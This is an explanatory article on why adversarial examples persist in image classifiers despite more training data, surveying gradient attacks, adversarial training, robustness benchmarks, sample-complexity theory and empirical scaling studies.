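# Why More Training Data Does Not Eliminate Adversarial Examples, and the Long Tail of Unforeseen Failures

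## What an adversarial example is and how one is found

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misjudges it, although a person would still judge it correctly. Most research on the subject concerns images. *When Images Fool AI Models*, in Communications of the ACM, includes the two standard examples: a photograph of a panda that a model labels a gibbon after someone adds a pattern of noise, and a stop sign that a model no longer recognises after someone puts a few black and white stickers on it.

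In 2013, when a large training set held about a million labelled photographs, researchers first reported that deep neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Developers now train on billions of images, and networks have become much more accurate on ordinary pictures, but they are still vulnerable. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that after a decade of work neural networks remain far less robust than human vision. Whether more data could close the gap depends on what causes the vulnerability and on the kind of data. Adversarial examples are different from rare situations that a system fails on because its training data held nothing like them. An adversary searches for inputs that cause failure, whereas a system meets rare situations by chance, so those failures are only as frequent as the situations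 themselves.

### Classifiers, loss and gradients

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed set. It receives the picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The list has 150,528 entries for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, and 3,072 for the small pictures in CIFAR-10, a research dataset with ten classes. Each entry is a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale the entries to between 0 and 1, which makes 1/255 the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

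Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between. Their behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. The network computes a score for each class, converts the scores into probabilities and returns the most probable class. Training searches for parameters that give low error on the training images. The error on an image x with correct label y is measured by the loss, L(θ, x, y). The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

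The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. A training program computes the gradient for a batch of images, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. An attacker can use the same calculation to change the image instead, holding the parameters fixed, computing the slopes with respect to the pixel values, and moving the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. The attack takes little computation because one forward and one backward pass through the network give all 150,528 slopes at once.

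### Threat models and two kinds of accuracy

Before anyone can count failures, someone has to fix what counts as a small change. A threat model states which changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the model. The most studied one allows any change δ in which no pixel value moves by more than ε, the perturbation budget:

Δ = {δ : |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i}

This is called the ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") threat model. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most eight of the 255 steps. The ℓ₂ threat model instead limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot if the rest stay nearly unchanged.

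Write f(x) for the label that the classifier returns. Then δ is a successful adversarial perturbation of x if

f(x + δ) ≠ y and δ ∈ Δ.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use this definition with budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same throughout Δ. Two scores follow from it:

- standard accuracy = the share of test images with f(x) = y
- robust accuracy = the share of test images with f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ

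Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because the unchanged picture is one of the allowed variants. It is also a far harsher test, because a picture counts as a failure if the model misclassifies even one variant. At 8/255, each pixel value has up to 17 possible settings, so one CIFAR-10 picture can have as many as 17³⁰⁷² allowed variants, a number with about 3,780 digits.

### The discovery of 2013

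The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They asked for the smallest change r that makes a network return a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with all pixel values between 0 and 1.

Solving this exactly is hard in general, so they minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead. Reducing the loss moves the network's output towards the wrong label, and c sets how heavily changes to the picture are penalised. They adjusted c to get the label they wanted with as little change as possible. The method worked for every picture and network they tried. They altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled them as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two brightness steps out of 255.

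Szegedy and colleagues then compared these changes with random noise, using MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. A network still classified 51% of the digits correctly when noise made them hardly readable, but it classified none correctly after adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large as the noise.

Another experiment split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained networks on each half separately, and tested each network on adversarial examples made for the others. With the smallest changes that fooled the original network, examples made for a network trained on the first half caused an error rate of 5.9% in a network of the same design trained on the second half, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the changes were enlarged to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. The two networks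 shared only some adversarial examples, but they should have shared almost none if the examples were accidents of one particular sample of images.

Gradient attacks on simpler classifiers developed separately in computer security. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, used gradients to alter inputs so that they evaded several widely used kinds of classifier.

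### How small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets, each extremely improbable, but scattered so densely that one lies near almost every picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation, which starts from the most basic kind of classifier.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results: score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. A high score means one class, a low score the other. If an attacker adds ηᵢ to each pixel value, the score moves by the sum of the products wᵢηᵢ. The best choice within the budget is to move every value by the full ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every product is then positive, and with an average weight size of m the score moves by

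ε · m · n.

With n = 150,528 pixel values, m = 0.001 and ε = 8/255, the shift is 0.0314 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 4.7. In a classifier that converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, that is enough to raise the wrong class's probability from 10% to above 90%.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by ε, the positive and negative products mostly cancel. The typical shift in the score (the standard deviation, if all weights have the same size) is then ε · m · √n, or about 0.012. The chosen change moves the score 388 times as far, a ratio equal to √n for n = 150,528. With weights of unequal size the ratio is somewhat lower, about 310 if they follow a bell curve. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved that for linear classifiers the gap between robustness to random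 changes and robustness to adversarial ones grows in proportion to √n. For a CIFAR-10 picture, √n is only 55.

This arithmetic does not involve the number of training images. A linear classifier fitted to a billion pictures is as exposed as one fitted to a thousand if the average weight size is the same. The example is simplified because it holds the weight size fixed as the picture grows. Neural networks usually start training with smaller weights when they have more inputs. For common designs at that starting point, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that exposure still grows, but with the square root of the number of inputs, n, rather than with n itself.

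Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easy to train. If so, the trick should carry over, with the gradient in place of the weights. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where ∇ₓL is the list of slopes with respect to the pixels. The panda picture came from this formula with ε = 0.007, about the size of the smallest brightness step. On MNIST, with a much larger budget of 0.25, one step produced an error rate of 89.4% in a neural network, which gave its wrong answers an average confidence of 97.6%.

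They also tried training the network on altered pictures. Adding random noise of the same maximum size hardly changed the error rate under attack (86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise), but training on fresh gradient-sign examples lowered it to 17.9%. The linear account predicts this difference, since random changes nearly cancel in the score and so give the network almost nothing to learn from. The account also fits the finding that the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes along the gradient-sign direction, which suggests that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than tiny pockets.

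### Repeated steps, and training against them

A single step follows the slope at the starting picture, and on a curved surface that slope soon goes out of date. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes each time. It begins at a random point within the budget and then repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π stands for the projection: any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the allowed range. (The attack climbs the loss; "descent" refers to the same procedure with the sign reversed.)

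Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over pictures. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause within the threat model:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation finds the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network against it. In practice, each training step runs PGD on every image in the batch and updates the parameters on the attacked versions. The next step computes new attacks against the updated network. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no allowed attack could succeed, whatever method the attacker used.

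PGD finds a high point of the loss, with no guarantee that it is the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They also found that robustness depended heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. Networks trained on single-step examples with a large budget learned to handle that narrow set of pictures but had no resistance to PGD. This result also shows a limit of the linear account.

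Their CIFAR-10 network, which they trained and tested at 8/255, correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures, 56.1% after a single-step attack and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. The same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures. Adversarial training made the network more resistant to attack but lowered its standard accuracy by about eight points.

### Attacks without access to the model

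These attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters and has two main options. The first is to query the model repeatedly and keep any random changes that push its output toward an error. The second is to build a substitute model, make adversarial examples against it, and send them to the real target. This relies on transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. Communications of the ACM reported that Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow needed only 800 queries per classifier to produce examples that fooled one hosted by Amazon 96% of the time and one hosted by Google 89% of the time.

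Goodfellow and colleagues argued that different networks learn similar weights from the same task and are therefore weak in similar directions. It counts in favour of their account that it explains why models share mistakes. Examples made on one model are usually less effective against another than a direct attack would be. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 64.2% of PGD examples correctly when they came from an independently trained copy. Examples from a copy with ordinary training barely hurt it, leaving its accuracy at 86.0%. A defence can therefore look strong simply because its testers used examples made on other models.

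### Measuring robustness

Nobody can try every δ in Δ, and calculating robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. Testers instead run attacks and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. A better attack might have succeeded on some of those pictures, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Certified methods prove that no change in Δ alters the network's answer for a given picture. They give a lower bound, often far below the true figure.

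The upper bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested one defended network that scored 89.48% under one form of PGD and 0% under another. The cross-entropy loss is partly responsible for such gaps. When a network gives its answer a probability extremely close to 1, the slopes of the loss become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and stalls, even when adversarial examples are close by.

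Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of them replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth makes random changes without using gradients. A picture counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 it was more than ten points lower. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

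RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on submitted models, with fixed budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet. A fourth track uses an ℓ₂ budget on CIFAR-10. The organisers exclude designs that mainly make gradients hard to compute, and they invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. If an outside attack gives a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard lists both results in separate columns. By July 2026 the four tracks held 186 adversarially trained models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared them with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design and found an average loss of standard accuracy ranging from 3.5 points on the CIFAR-10 ℓ₂ track to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100.

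### What "more training data" can mean

People who disagree about whether more data will solve the problem often mean different things, and the adversarial training formula distinguishes these meanings.

*More ordinary images* means more training pairs (x, y) without any attack, so the objective has no inner maximisation. Training lowers the network's average loss on pictures that occur in the world, but the objective does not include the loss on the worst picture within ε of each one.

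*More attacked images of a known kind* means training on more points inside a fixed Δ. A developer can compute some of these points from existing pictures, since every training step produces new ones. New photographs also help, because they give attacks more starting points. In the experiments of *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), networks needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without an attack. RobustBench marks the entries that used extra data, because Croce and colleagues regard such data as a clear advantage for both standard and robust accuracy. An ordinary photograph can therefore improve robustness much more when the developer attacks it during training.

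*More kinds of attack* means enlarging Δ, for instance with rotations, colour shifts or stickers. Any guarantee that adversarial training offers covers only the changes in Δ, so a network can resist every change of up to 8/255 per pixel and still fail on a slightly rotated picture. The definition of an adversarial example depends on what a person would still judge correctly. Nobody has managed to write that down as a set, and ε is a convenient substitute for it.

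## How much data robustness needs in theory

Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error. It can be much higher for robust learning than for ordinary learning, and mathematicians can calculate how much higher in simple models of data. Below, d is the number of entries in an input and n is the number of training examples (above, n was the number of pixel values).

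### Rare errors can lie close to almost every input

Ordinary error is 100% minus standard accuracy, and robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. Ordinary error can be very small while robust error is close to 100%, because in a high-dimensional space the misclassified inputs can have a very low total probability and still lie close to nearly every point.

A calculation with made-up data shows how. Each input is a list of a million numbers. In one class, each number is +1 or −1 according to a hidden pattern, plus bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 20.7. In the other class, the pattern's signs are reversed. A single number carries almost no information about the class, but a million together identify it well. A linear classifier can be built from one labelled example by using that example's entries as weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. On new inputs, its score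 for the correct class averages about 48, with a standard deviation of 20.7. The classifier makes an error when this score falls below zero, which happens about 1% of the time.

If an attacker can change each number by up to 1/4, about an eightieth of the noise, the best attack lowers the score by 1/4 times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 798, so the score drops by about 200. Scores above 130 are already extremely rare, so the attack succeeds on practically every input, even though the classifier is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs.

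### The Gaussian model

These made-up data follow a model that Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues analysed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. A hidden vector θ of length √d separates two classes. An input with label y (+1 or −1, equally likely) is y·θ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each entry. σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), with a constant small enough that a classifier trained on one example has an ordinary error of at most 1% with high probability, however large d is.

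Robust learning costs more. The average of n examples, each multiplied by its label, gives a linear classifier with at most 1% robust error once

n ≥ c · ε²√d,

where c is a constant and ε is at most 1/4. (For budgets below ¼·d^(−1/4), one example is still enough.) In the other direction, if n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the robust error averages at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is practically a coin toss. This lower bound holds for every learning algorithm and every kind of classifier, whatever its size or computing power.

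The proof of the lower bound starts from the fact that n noisy examples give little information about θ, so the best estimate of each entry of θ is close to zero. If no entry of that estimate is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every input in the +1 class and add it to every input in the −1 class. No learner that has seen only those n examples can then tell the two classes apart. The attacker needs only one shift per class, and it works against every learner, so adversarial examples transfer between models even in this simple setting.

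At ε = 1/4, the quantity ε²√d is 6.25 for d = 10,000 and 62.5 for d = 1,000,000. Inputs with a hundred times as many numbers therefore need about ten times as many examples for robustness, while ordinary learning still needs one. The main theorems give only this growth rate, not the number of examples, because they leave the constants unspecified. The detailed proof shows that 64ε²√d examples, or 400 and 4,000, are enough when the noise is weak, but far fewer may do. The corresponding lower bound is less than one example at both sizes, so it is uninformative there. For the million-number data above, direct calculation shows that the averaging classifier reaches 1% robust error after about 28 examples. With 10,000 numbers, and noise that again makes the ordinary error 1%, it needs about six, so the full tenfold growth appears only for larger inputs.

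In the theorem's model, a learner can become robust with enough data, and the amount needed grows only with the square root of the input size. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the same might be true of image networks. Their CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on almost all of its training images but on only 47% of test images, as one would expect if it had too little data. Robustness could also take fewer examples for photographs than for the model's data. The noise in photographs may be weaker relative to the signal, and the lower bound averages over all possible patterns θ, so a learner with good built-in assumptions about images might need less data.

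### Black-and-white pixels

In a companion model, every entry of an input is either +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ. One training example can again be enough for 1% ordinary error. With d = 10,000 entries, one example is enough even when entries match the pattern only 62% of the time (τ = 0.12).

A linear classifier needs on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to be robust here, much as in the Gaussian model, and no number of examples makes it robust to attacks with ε above 3τ. A slightly non-linear classifier avoids both problems by first replacing every non-negative entry with +1 and every negative entry with −1. Since the original entries were all +1 or −1, this step undoes any attack with ε below 1, and one training example is then enough for 1% robust error.

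MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which let Schmidt and colleagues test the idea on real images. Adding a fixed thresholding layer at the front of the network greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference.

Ordinary learning takes the same number of samples in both models, but robust learning takes about √d times as many in one as in the other. The extra data needed for robustness therefore depends on how the data are distributed and, in the binary model, on which classifiers the learner may choose from. One cannot tell from the number of training images alone whether a dataset is large enough.

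### Bounds for the worst case

Schmidt and colleagues left open whether an attacker raises the number of examples needed to learn a linear classifier when the learner must cope with any distribution. Without an attacker, that number is about d. Two papers from 2026 answer the question for linear classifiers and for much more general classes of model.

Learning theorists measure a class of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, this is about the number of input dimensions. Without an attacker, the number of examples needed in the worst case is proportional to the VC dimension. With an attacker, the best general bound used to be exponential in the VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduced it to a linear bound. *Adversarially Robust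 PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors, even when no model in the class is perfect. This result holds for any threat model the learner knows in advance.

This does not contradict the Gaussian result, which concerns one unusually easy distribution rather than the worst case. In the worst case, ordinary learning of a linear classifier whose inputs are a million numbers each already takes on the order of a million examples. On the Gaussian data it takes one, so the number needed for robust learning, which grows like √d, looks large by comparison. Hanneke and Shaeiri describe the extra data needed in the Gaussian model as specific to its distribution.

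The new bounds also depend on how the learner trains. For some classes and threat models, a single adversarially trained model can keep failing however many examples it is trained on. Both papers instead use a learner that trains many models on random parts of the data and combines their predictions by majority vote. Each model may have an error near most inputs, but the models tend to err at different points. To make the combined prediction wrong, an attacker must find one altered input that fools at least half the models.

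Voting can reduce the data needed but require more computation. Montasser proved that for some classes the number of training runs must grow exponentially with the VC dimension, even with unlimited examples, although the number grows far more slowly for linear classifiers and some neural networks. Each run must also find the model with the fewest robust errors on its data, and adversarial training only approximates that. The theorems show that data need not be the limiting factor in the worst case, but they don't provide a practical way to train a large network.

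Part of the difficulty comes from requiring protection against *every* allowed change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, for some classes, a learner can resist all but an arbitrarily small share of changes with no more data than ordinary learning needs. That helps against random disturbances, but an attacker can search for the changes the learner doesn't resist.

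### Unlabelled images can pay the extra cost

Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) returned to the Gaussian model and proved that all the extra examples can be unlabelled. They scaled the noise so that n₀ labelled examples give an ordinary error of at most one third. Learning from labelled data then achieves a robust error of 0.1% with 4n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) examples. With only n₀ labels, 288n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled inputs are enough to achieve the same robust error. This bound is 72 times as large but grows at the same rate.

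In this method, called self-training, a classifier trained on the few labeled inputs guesses labels for the others, and the learner averages those inputs as before. Wrong guesses cancel some of the signal, but right guesses outnumber them. With high probability, at least a sixth of the signal survives, while the noise averages out.

The proof assumes that the unlabelled inputs come from the same two classes. If only half of them do and the rest are pure noise, the learner needs twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many inputs in total. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) independently reached similar conclusions, also in simple statistical models.

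Carmon and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by adding 500,000 unlabelled pictures to its 50,000 labelled ones. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 62.5% under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for the method they built on, which did not use the extra pictures. A network trained in the ordinary way on the same enlarged dataset reached 96.4% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so the extra pictures improved robustness only when the training procedure included attacks on them. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, using true labels instead of guessed ones for 531,000 extra pictures raised robust accuracy by at most one percentage point.

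### When more data makes things worse

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) describes settings in which extra training data increased adversarially trained classifiers' error on unaltered test inputs. The results do not show that robust accuracy also falls.

The main setting is a Gaussian model with a cap on each weight and a linear loss, which keeps falling as the correct answer's score rises, even when the answer is already right. The attacker can change each entry of an input by up to ε. If ε is small compared with the signal in each entry, more data always helps. If ε is at least as large as the signal, the loss on unaltered inputs eventually rises with every new example. The attacker can then cancel the signal, so the best robust weight is zero. A learner with few examples sometimes overestimates the signal and keeps a weight that happens to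 be useful on unaltered inputs, but drops it as the estimate improves.

They also derived a middle range of budgets in which the loss falls, rises and falls again. But the formula they used reverses a weight when the estimated signal is below ε, when the weight should be zero to minimise the robust loss. With the correct weight, the loss in this range falls steadily. Their separate simulations of a one-number classifier, which they scored by its share of errors, did show a rise followed by a fall.

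Another of their examples places pairs of points from opposite classes closer together than the budget. A classifier that learns one point robustly must then misclassify its partner, so errors accumulate as examples arrive. In this example and in the large-budget Gaussian case, the attacker can erase the difference between the classes. Researchers normally choose a budget small enough to avoid this. But more data can also hurt at somewhat smaller budgets. For a simple two-dimensional classifier, the loss rose with more data at a budget of 0.7 when the signal in each entry was 1.

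Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, reported that with ordinary training, resistance to attack first fell and then rose towards 100% as the dataset grew. The evidence for the rise is weak. To enlarge the datasets beyond their original size, they used images from a generative network, and the trained classifiers became so confident that their gradients nearly vanished. They took this as a sign of real robustness, but vanishing gradients can also stall an attack on a classifier that isn't robust, as they do with PGD.

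### The law of robustness

Extra data may also demand a larger network. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. If the constant is small, small perturbations cannot move the output far. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples closely must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

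√(nd / p),

leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise. Fitting n examples at all takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about n·d. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 entries each, n·d is about 154 million. If a developer collects four times as many examples and keeps the network the same size, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant doubles.

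The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value on almost all inputs. As a result, a function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ different functions, so we can expect one of them to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

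The theorem assumes isoperimetry, noisy labels that the model fits more closely than the noise justifies, and weights that are not enormous. The bound may not hold if training stops before the model fits the noise. The theorem also covers only the fit to training data, so a network large enough to satisfy the bound may still fail on new pictures. Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They called this comparison highly speculative, partly because nobody knows the effective dimension of photographs, which may be far below the number of pixels.

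Without isoperimetry, the required size may be much smaller. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that about n parameters may be enough for general distributions. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the law to robust error on new data, which Bubeck and Sellke had listed as an open problem. One of its lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant grows like n^(1/d). For a billion pictures of CIFAR-10 size, n^(1/d) is only about 1.007, so this bound barely restricts an image classifier.

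### Blind spots between the training images

Most of these theorems assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, studied test images that differ slightly from the training images. They measured the distance from each test image to its five nearest training images, using a network's internal features instead of raw pixels. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), attacks on adversarially trained networks succeeded more often on test images that were further from the training data.

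They then moved images away from the training data by slightly reducing the contrast of MNIST digits and sometimes adding a grey background. People could still read the digits easily, and so could the network when the images were not attacked. Lower contrast makes a fixed perturbation budget relatively larger, so they also counted successful attacks with the budget reduced in proportion.

| Change to the MNIST test images | Accuracy before attack | Attack success, budget 0.3 | Attack success, reduced budget |
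|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Contrast × 0.9 | 98.3% | 75.2% | 15.2% |
| Contrast × 0.9, brightness + 0.05 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.5% |
| Contrast × 0.8, brightness + 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |

Under the reduced budget, most of the jump at × 0.9 disappears when only the contrast is changed, but the jump remains when the grey background is added too. The shifted images were hardly any further from the training data by the distance measure, so a defender could not reliably use that measure to detect them.

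Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial training protects the neighbourhoods of its training images and leaves "blind spots" between them. They also concluded that no practical dataset can fill these blind spots when images vary in many ways, but their experiment supports this second conclusion less well. A developer who knows about contrast shifts can add them to the training set, and Zhang and colleagues accept that this may remove some blind spots. Their claim that others will always remain rests on the number of ways images can vary, and they did not test it with larger datasets.

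## What more data has bought in measured robustness

Worst-case attacks are a poor measure of how much ordinary training images help, because almost every network trained in the ordinary way scores zero against them. Croce and colleagues list a standard ResNet-50, a common image network, at 76.52% standard accuracy on ImageNet and 0.00% robust accuracy. Milder alterations, such as masks and blur, fool some models more than others, so they can show whether data makes a difference. To study attacked images, researchers can train new networks and measure their robust accuracy directly.

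### Ordinary images, from a million to 22 billion

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested each model on six families of altered ImageNet pictures:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- a half-transparent pattern of circles, modelled on the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots
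- half-transparent masks of nested polygons, with adjustable shapes and colours
- objects cut out of their pictures and pasted onto black or noisy backgrounds
- noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, 19 kinds in all (a dataset called ImageNet-C)
- paintings, embroidery, sketches and other renditions of the same kinds of object (ImageNet-R)

The attack success rate here is the share of pictures a model first classified correctly and then got wrong after the alteration. For the last two families, Zimmerli and colleagues estimated it from the drop in accuracy, a shortcut that gave figures about three points too low when they checked it on other families. Each model's overall score is the average over the six families. The best-fitting line through the 36 scores was

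attack success (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images).

The line gives a failure rate of 36% for 1.2 million images (logarithm 6.08) and 23% for 22 billion (logarithm 10.34). An 18,000-fold increase in data went with a fall of 13 points, a little over a third of the failures. The line reaches zero at about 4 × 10¹⁷ images, 18 million times the size of the largest training sets in the comparison.

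That figure is very uncertain. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted separate lines to models trained on web-crawled images and to all other models, the lines reached zero at 7.65 × 10¹⁵ and 2.63 × 10¹⁴ images, respectively. The three estimates differ by a factor of up to 1,500, as expected when lines are extended so far beyond their data. But even the lowest is about 12,000 times 22 billion, which supports their conclusion that scale alone cannot close the gap.

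### Data, model size and curation

Large datasets usually go with large models. In this sample, the correlation between the two sizes was 0.59, so the line above credits data with some of the effect of model size. A second fit separated them:

attack success (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters).

Here, increasing the data tenfold lowers attack success by less than half a point, while increasing the parameters tenfold lowers it by 12.5 points. At a fixed model size, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower attack success by only two points.

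This second fit probably understates the value of data. The 36 models also differ in design and training method, so pairs with nearly the same design give a cleaner comparison. One CLIP model, which learns from web pictures paired with text, scored 27.1% after training on 400 million pictures, and another scored 24.3% after training on 2.5 billion. BEiTv2 went from 25.4% to 20.1% when its later training stages grew from 1.2 million pictures to 14 million. A smaller CLIP design went from 41.9% to 40.2% when its training data grew from 413 million pictures to 2 billion. These differences are roughly 3.5, 5 and 2.5 points per tenfold increase in data, much closer to the first fit than to the second. Three pairs are not many, but they suggest that ordinary data helps a little even when the model stays the same size.

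The benefit of more data depends on the type of alteration. Attack success fell most steeply with dataset size on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings and sketches. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that huge web datasets already contain such renditions, whereas training data typically lacks noise and blur like that in ImageNet-C. PaliGemma, a model that reads both images and text, had the largest training set, at just over 22 billion images. It failed on 15% of the renditions but on 67% of the pictures behind circle masks. Its overall failure rate was 32%, nine percentage points higher than the trend line predicts.

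The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest overall failure rate, 10.3%. DINOv2 learns without labels from 142 million selected images. Two SigLIP models of similar size, trained on about 155 times as many web pictures, failed on 15.6% and 18.9%. Zimmerli and colleagues take this as evidence that the quality of data can matter more than the amount. However, DINOv2's training method also differs, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of curation. Model size matters too, since the smallest DINOv2 model learned from the same images and failed on 32.6%. Selection can also do harm. A CLIP model trained on 2 billion filtered pictures did well on colour shifts but failed on 87.7% of pictures under the heaviest circle mask, compared with 83.0% for the CLIP model trained on 400 million pictures. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter had removed photographs of partly hidden objects.

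All these rates are averages over alterations fixed in advance, but an adversary would pick whichever works best. Against the largest DINOv2 model, choosing the heaviest circle mask raises attack success from 10.3% to 26.6%. An attacker with access to gradients could search much further, but Zimmerli and colleagues did not test gradient attacks. Their results are better evidence about disturbances that do not adapt to the model than about determined attackers.

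### Training on masks

Zimmerli and colleagues also compared people with models, using the polygon mask that had caused the most errors in some models. Six people sorted pictures into ten easily distinguished classes and saw 25 pictures at each mask strength. The models chose among the same ten classes but saw the full dataset.

| Accuracy at mask opacity (out of 255) | 0 | 64 | 96 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
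| People (average of six) | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50, further trained on masks | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| CLIP, base size | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| DINOv2, base size | 100.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |

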